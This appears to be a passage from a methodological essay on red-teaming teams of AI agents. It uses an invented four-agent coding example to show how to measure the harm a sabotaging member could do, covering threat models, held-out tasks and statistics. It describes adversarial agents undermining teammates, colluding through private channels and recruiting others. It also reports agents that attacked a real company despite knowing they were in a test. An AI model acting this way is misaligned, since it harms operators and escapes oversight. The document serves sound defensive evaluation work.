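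The OpenAI agents knew they were in a test and attacked a real company anyway. This is good evidence that knowing about a test does not keep agents within its rules, but weaker evidence of what the same agents would do in ordinary work, where there would be no scoring program to fool.

Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters less when it has been told to attack. A prompted model might still hold back in an obvious test, or attack more freely because it expects no real damage. Either response changes the strength of the attack, which a red team can measure and try to improve. If the red team instead selects a policy by how much harm it does in the test, recognising the test can hardly weaken the result.

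But the honest members of the team can also recognise a test. Suspicion might make them more guarded, much as an explicit warning slowed agreement in the consensus game. If so, the same attack might do more harm to a team that believes its work is real.

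## Designing a worst-case adversary for an agent team

Suppose a company uses a team of four agents to write small programs. A planner divides up the job, a coder writes the program, a tester checks it, and a reviewer decides what the team submits. The company wants to know how much worse the team could do if one member turned against it. It has records of 600 finished jobs, each with hidden tests that show whether a program works. The honest team completes 80% of them. The example and its numbers are invented, but the same steps would suit any team whose results a program can score.

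The researchers randomly split the jobs into 300 development tasks and 300 held-out tasks. The red team can practise on the development tasks as much as its budget allows, but it doesn't see the held-out tasks before the final measurement. Using the company's own jobs narrows the part of the realism gap that comes from artificial tasks.

### Setting the rules

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise researchers who test machine-learning systems against deliberately altered inputs. They ask for a threat model, which is a statement of the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For an agent team, the threat model defines P, the set of attack policies that the adversary may use. The company's could read:

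- Goal: lower the share of tasks that the team completes.
- Knowledge: all members' instructions, the models they run on, the order of work and the checks.
- Capabilities: send the messages and files that its role normally sends. It can't touch the hidden tests or another member's instructions.

The adversary knows this much because security engineers assume that an attacker knows how the system works, a rule they call Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender a few secrets if the secrets are easy to replace and the attacker can't extract them. For example, the team could pick at random which programs get a second check, as long as it makes a new draw each time. A secret phrase in the reviewer's instructions would be a poor choice because the reviewer might repeat it in a message.

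### Assigned work and choice of role

The adversary must also keep doing its assigned work, or the search may end with an agent that stops working, as in the cooperative games. The company's researchers can check this by measuring the adversary's own output. For example, if an honest coder's programs pass the tests that the team can see on 90% of tasks, the researchers could disqualify any adversary policy that scores below 85%.

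The 5-point margin lets the adversary hand in nothing on one task in 20, so up to 5 points of the team's loss could come from refusing to work. A stricter minimum would reduce this loss but is harder to apply fairly, because over 300 tasks an honest coder would fall below a minimum of 88% about one time in ten by chance.

The other roles need their own minimums. For example, an independent grader could compare the planner's plans with the customer's requirements without seeing how the team did. The researchers also separately measure what the team loses when a member returns nothing.

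The adversary can choose its role in the team. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) describes a simple way to cover the possible roles by having each agent play the adversary once, using the same model as its teammates. The benchmark leaves out trivial cases, where the adversary's role would let it carry out the harmful action directly.

In the company's study, the red team develops an attack for each of the four roles, then uses the development tasks to pick one. It has to name that role before the final measurement on the held-out tasks. Some operators may distrust a particular member in one of the other three roles, but measuring those roles on the held-out tasks too would take 900 more runs.

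### Practice on the development tasks

During development, the red team runs its attack policy and reads the transcripts to try to improve it. It may also train the model, since prompting can elicit much less than the model is capable of. The red team should judge every change by the agent team's loss rather than by how bad the adversary looks on its own.

The damage a malicious model does can depend on how it was made. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) made malicious models in several ways and put them into the same systems. One was prompted, and another was trained by reinforcement learning with the reward reversed, so that worse answers earned more. In systems where a router sent each question to a single model, the prompted model lowered performance by 3.24% on average and the trained one by 12.29%.

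The order differed in the two systems where models exchanged messages. In averages calculated from the scores that Yang and colleagues report, the prompted model lowered those systems' scores by about 1 point, while the model trained with reversed rewards raised them by about 2. Models fine-tuned on bad answers did the most harm, lowering scores by about 3.5 points. The model with reversed rewards had been trained to give bad answers when working alone, and its teammates may have found those answers easy to reject or correct.

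The baseline probably contributed as well. Yang and colleagues compared five honest models with the same five plus a malicious sixth, so the extra member could have helped despite being malicious. In the company's study, both teams have four members, and an honest agent fills the adversary's role in the baseline.

### Why the final tasks must be new

Suppose the company also counts serious failures, which matter more than a lost task. In a serious failure, the team submits a billing program that passes all its own checks but charges customers the wrong amount. The honest team almost never does this.

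Suppose the red team has 20 policies, each of which causes a serious failure in 20% of runs, and tries each one 25 times. Each policy causes five failures on average, but the luckiest of the 20 causes about nine on average. The red team would pick that policy and might report a success rate of about 36%, although it is no better than the others and its expected rate on new tasks is still 20%.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested whether attackers could hijack a single AI agent. A red team developed attacks on a random subset of tasks and measured them on held-out ones. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. If CAISI chose the strongest new attack by its held-out score, selection bias would inflate the 81% slightly, but far too little to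 explain a rise of 70 points.

Before the final measurement, the red team hands over its complete policy, including the model, the prompts, any supporting programs and the rule for choosing between tactics. The researchers then freeze both the policy and the agent team. The policy can still respond to what teammates write, because its individual actions are not fixed in advance.

The frozen rule has to specify how the adversary chooses a tactic for each task. For image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues recommend applying every attack to every image and counting the image as a failure if any attack succeeds. This would mislead in an agent team because its results vary from run to run. The honest team fails 20% of tasks. If those failures occur at random, four harmless policies would produce at least one failure on 59% of tasks (1 − 0.8⁴) and would appear to nearly triple the failure rate.

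### What a count of zero means

If a policy causes no serious failures in n runs, its true rate could still be above zero. The highest rate q that remains plausible at the one-sided 95% level satisfies

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05.

The left side is the chance of seeing no successful attacks in n independent runs when the true success rate is q. For 25 runs, the upper limit on q is 11.3%, so a policy that never succeeded in those runs could still have a true success rate of about one in nine. Getting the limit below 1% requires 299 runs without a success, so 300 held-out tasks is a sensible number. The limit applies only to the policy tested, and another policy might succeed every time.

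The usual error bar would understate this uncertainty. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out that the formula gives an error of zero when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. In their simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions.

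Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which still has a sensible width when there are no successes. Berdoz and colleagues used Wilson intervals for their consensus games. With no successes in 25 runs, the upper end of the two-sided 95% Wilson interval is 13.3%. This is higher than the 11.3% limit mainly because the two-sided interval splits the permitted error between both ends.

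Repeating the same task adds less information than running new ones. Suppose the researchers run 30 tasks ten times each and see no serious failures. If every task gave the same result each time, the 300 runs would provide only as much information as 30, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be 9.5% instead of 1%.

When CAISI's red team made 25 attempts at each of five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Some of the tasks must have been much harder than others, because if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 attempts at each task would almost certainly have succeeded.

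The ordinary margin-of-error formula is good enough for the loss in completed tasks with 300 held-out tasks. Suppose the honest team completes 80% of them and the attacked team completes 62%, a loss of 18 points. If each team had its own 300 tasks, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way.

Giving both teams the same tasks reduces the margin of error, because difficult tasks then affect both scores. If only the honest team succeeds on 60 tasks and only the attacked team succeeds on six, the loss is still 18 points, but the margin falls to about 5.

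### One result for each affordance

The researchers repeat the final measurement as they add affordances one at a time, so each stage in the table includes the affordances of the stages above it. The adversary is always the coder in the first two stages, and from the third stage on it has the role the red team chose. The losses in the table are invented.

| Stage | Loss in points | Part of the realism gap that may widen |
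|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 5 | |
| Knowledge of the team | 7 | Realism of the team, if a real member couldn't read the others' instructions |
| Choice of role | 12 | Realism of the team, if the operator assigns the roles |
| Practice on development tasks | 15 | Teammates' reactions, because they forget every practice attempt |
| Trained model | 18 | Motive, because training sets a goal that a real agent may not have |

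The affordances narrow only one of the gap's four parts, the adversary's strength. The rest of the design has to address the other three. Using the company's own jobs makes the tasks more realistic, and the work requirement keeps the adversary similar to an agent that a supervisor would leave in place. The study does not show whether a real agent would want to sabotage the team.

The loss should never fall as the adversary gains affordances, because the adversary can always ignore a new one and keep its earlier policy. Carlini and colleagues similarly recommend checking that attackers with more freedom do better. If the trained model does clearly less harm than the untrained one, the training has gone wrong.

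With margins of error of about 5 points, the researchers can't tell whether knowledge of the team added 2 points. If two policies lead to different results on 10% of tasks, the researchers would need about 960 held-out tasks to measure a 2-point difference with a margin of error of 2 points. A smaller study can still compare the first stage with the last.

The size of each step also depends on the order in which the affordances are added. In the table, choice of role adds 5 points for an adversary that already knows the team, but an adversary without that knowledge might choose badly and gain nothing. To separate the four affordances fully, the researchers would have to test all 16 combinations, which takes 4,800 runs on the held-out tasks. The staged version needs 2,100, including 300 with the honest team and 300 with the chosen member returning nothing.

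### Testing again after a defence

Suppose the company responds to the 18-point loss by adding a second reviewer, and the old attack now causes a loss of only 4 points. That result applies to an adversary that copies the old attack and doesn't know about the new reviewer. The red team goes back to the development tasks and, after some weeks, finds a policy that causes a 14-point loss. The company should publish both the 4-point and 14-point results.

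In 2019, Carlini and colleagues had already made it central to their advice that tests must adapt to the defence. Researchers had often tested new defences by running attacks developed against older systems in their standard settings. Carlini and colleagues considered such a test "of very limited utility". They wanted designers to finish a defence and then try as hard as they could to break it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramer, Carlini and colleagues got past 13 published defences whose designers had already attempted adaptive tests.

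They also call for results without an attack, since a defence that makes ordinary work worse may not be worth using. Suppose the second reviewer rejects some good programs and lowers the honest team's score from 80 to 78. Under attack, the team then scores 64 (78 − 14), compared with 62 before. The loss from the attack fell by 4 points, but the score under attack rose by only 2. Because the reviewer lowers the score by 2 points without an attack and raises it by 2 with one, it improves the average score, counting only completed tasks, only if more than half the tasks are under attack.

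### An adversary stronger than any real agent

Critics can fairly say that no real coder agent would have weeks of practice against copies of its teammates. If the company spends as though it had such a coder, it may pay for protection it doesn't need, as the second reviewer shows.

A company confident that its agents can't practise or choose their roles can use the result from an earlier stage, 7 points instead of 18. It has to justify that choice, though, because an agent can use an attack that somebody else found, as a human player did with the ring attack on KataGo. An agent from an outside supplier could also have had training that the company knows nothing about.

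Testing against a very strong adversary can be useful even if nobody is hostile. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a powerful adversary can't make a system fail, accidents are unlikely to do so either.

The 18 points describe how much harm is possible under the stated rules, and they are excessively cautious only as a forecast.

### Dependence on the red team's skill and budget

Another red team might have found a loss of 10 points, or 25. The company can't remove this dependence on the red team, but it can measure part of it. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps in an automatic search and checking that the attack doesn't improve. The company could do the same with the red team's time. If the team's best policy causes a loss of 10 points after one week, 14 after two, 17 after four and 18 after eight, the last doubling added only 1 point.

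These interim figures also need fresh tasks. In the earlier example, where all the policies were equally good, testing 40 policies instead of 20 would raise the best apparent success rate from about 36% to 38.5%, even though the red team had found nothing better. The company can set aside some development tasks for these checks so that the held-out tasks stay unseen.

A flat curve may also mean that the search is stuck, as happened to several attackers in the Go arms race. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a new attack on a system with a deliberate flaw. Without telling the red team, the company's researchers could build a version of the agent team whose reviewer accepts any program that the tester calls finished. If the red team doesn't find this flaw, its failure to find others is little evidence that they don't exist. Finding an easy flaw doesn't show that the red team would find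 a subtle one, so the researchers should plant several of varying difficulty.

If two red teams work separately, the overlap between their findings can give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both have missed. Suppose one team finds eight weaknesses and the other six, with four in common. The method biologists use to estimate animal populations from repeated catches gives a total of 8 × 6 / 4 = 12 weaknesses. The teams have found ten, which leaves about two. This estimate assumes that each weakness is equally easy to find and that one team finding a weakness doesn't make the other more likely to find it. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the true total is probably higher.

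Outsiders can add effort and different ideas. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, recommends red-teaming competitions because security tests have to keep up with attackers who tailor their methods to each target.

### Teammates that learn

In the study so far, the other three agents remember nothing between tasks, so the measured loss may be too high for a team that learns to discount a bad member. There is some evidence that such learning can help. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) tested a method that learns which agents should communicate, and replaced one of three agents with an adversary that deliberately gave wrong answers. It reports that accuracy fell by 2.86 percentage points, compared with 8.57 to 10.00 for earlier methods. These figures would fit a test of 70 questions, in which case the drop was two questions for the new method and six or seven for the earlier ones.

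*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) claims that a team can tolerate an adversarial majority if it scores its members' credibility.

However, such a team can most easily recognise an adversary that is always wrong, and one that first earned trust could gain influence from the same scores. If the company's team learns in real use, it should therefore also learn during the test, and the red team should practise against the learning team. This narrows the part of the realism gap that comes from teammates' reactions.

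The test would then need long sequences of tasks. The researchers could run 25 sequences of 40 tasks each and compare the loss on the first ten tasks with the loss on the last ten. This would produce 1,000 results, but only 25 independent observations for questions about a whole sequence, because tasks in the same sequence share a history. If the adversary never gained lasting control in any sequence, the upper limit would again be 11.3%.

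### More than one adversary

Using two adversaries greatly enlarges the search. A team of ten agents has 45 possible pairs. If each adversary can use one of four tactics, each pair has 16 combinations of tactics, for a total of 720. Testing each of these 25 times takes 18,000 runs. Selection bias grows too. If every combination truly succeeded 20% of the time, the best of the 720 would appear to succeed about 48% of the time.

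The red team could start with single adversaries, which gives 40 combinations of agent and tactic, and then pair the five most harmful with every other agent and tactic. This search tests at most 220 combinations, but it misses any pair in which neither agent does much harm alone. A coder's error and a tester's false approval might be such a pair, if an honest tester would catch the error and an honest coder gives the tester nothing harmful to approve.

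Yang and colleagues found that malicious models that behaved similarly did more harm together than a varied group, so it may make sense to start with the 180 combinations in which both adversaries use the same tactic. However, they tested this on only two systems and three datasets, and a coder and a tester may need different tactics.

The rules must also state how the adversaries can communicate. They might not know about each other, they might know but read only each other's ordinary messages, or they might have a private channel. Even without any channel, two agents can follow a shared plan if the red team writes their policies together. Researchers should report these cases separately because they describe different threats. For example, a private channel is a more realistic assumption for two agents from the same dishonest supplier than for two that went wrong independently.

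*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares independent adversaries with ones that adjusted to each other during a discussion. Averaged over three models and three sets of questions, agent teams answered 35.7% of questions correctly against independent adversaries and 30.3% against coordinating ones. The 5.34% drop that the abstract describes as relative is in percentage points, and the relative drop is about 15%.

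The effect varied widely between models. Coordination among adversaries lowered the scores of GPT-5-Nano teams by 11.6 points, Qwen-Plus teams by 3.3 points and GPT-3.5 teams by only 1.2. On one set of questions, independent adversaries had already reduced the GPT-3.5 teams to 4.75% correct, so coordination could lower their score very little further. To measure the value of coordination, researchers need tasks on which teams still have some success against independent adversaries.

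The number of adversaries may also change during a run. *PROVE* (2026), a study of collusion between agents that check each other's work, notes that OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another among the causes of the July attack. If the company's adversary could recruit the tester, a test that started with one adversary would end with two. The researchers can let the adversary try to persuade its teammates and record how many members are working against the task at the end of each run. They should attribute the resulting loss to one initial adversary, because the company would have started the job with only one bad agent.
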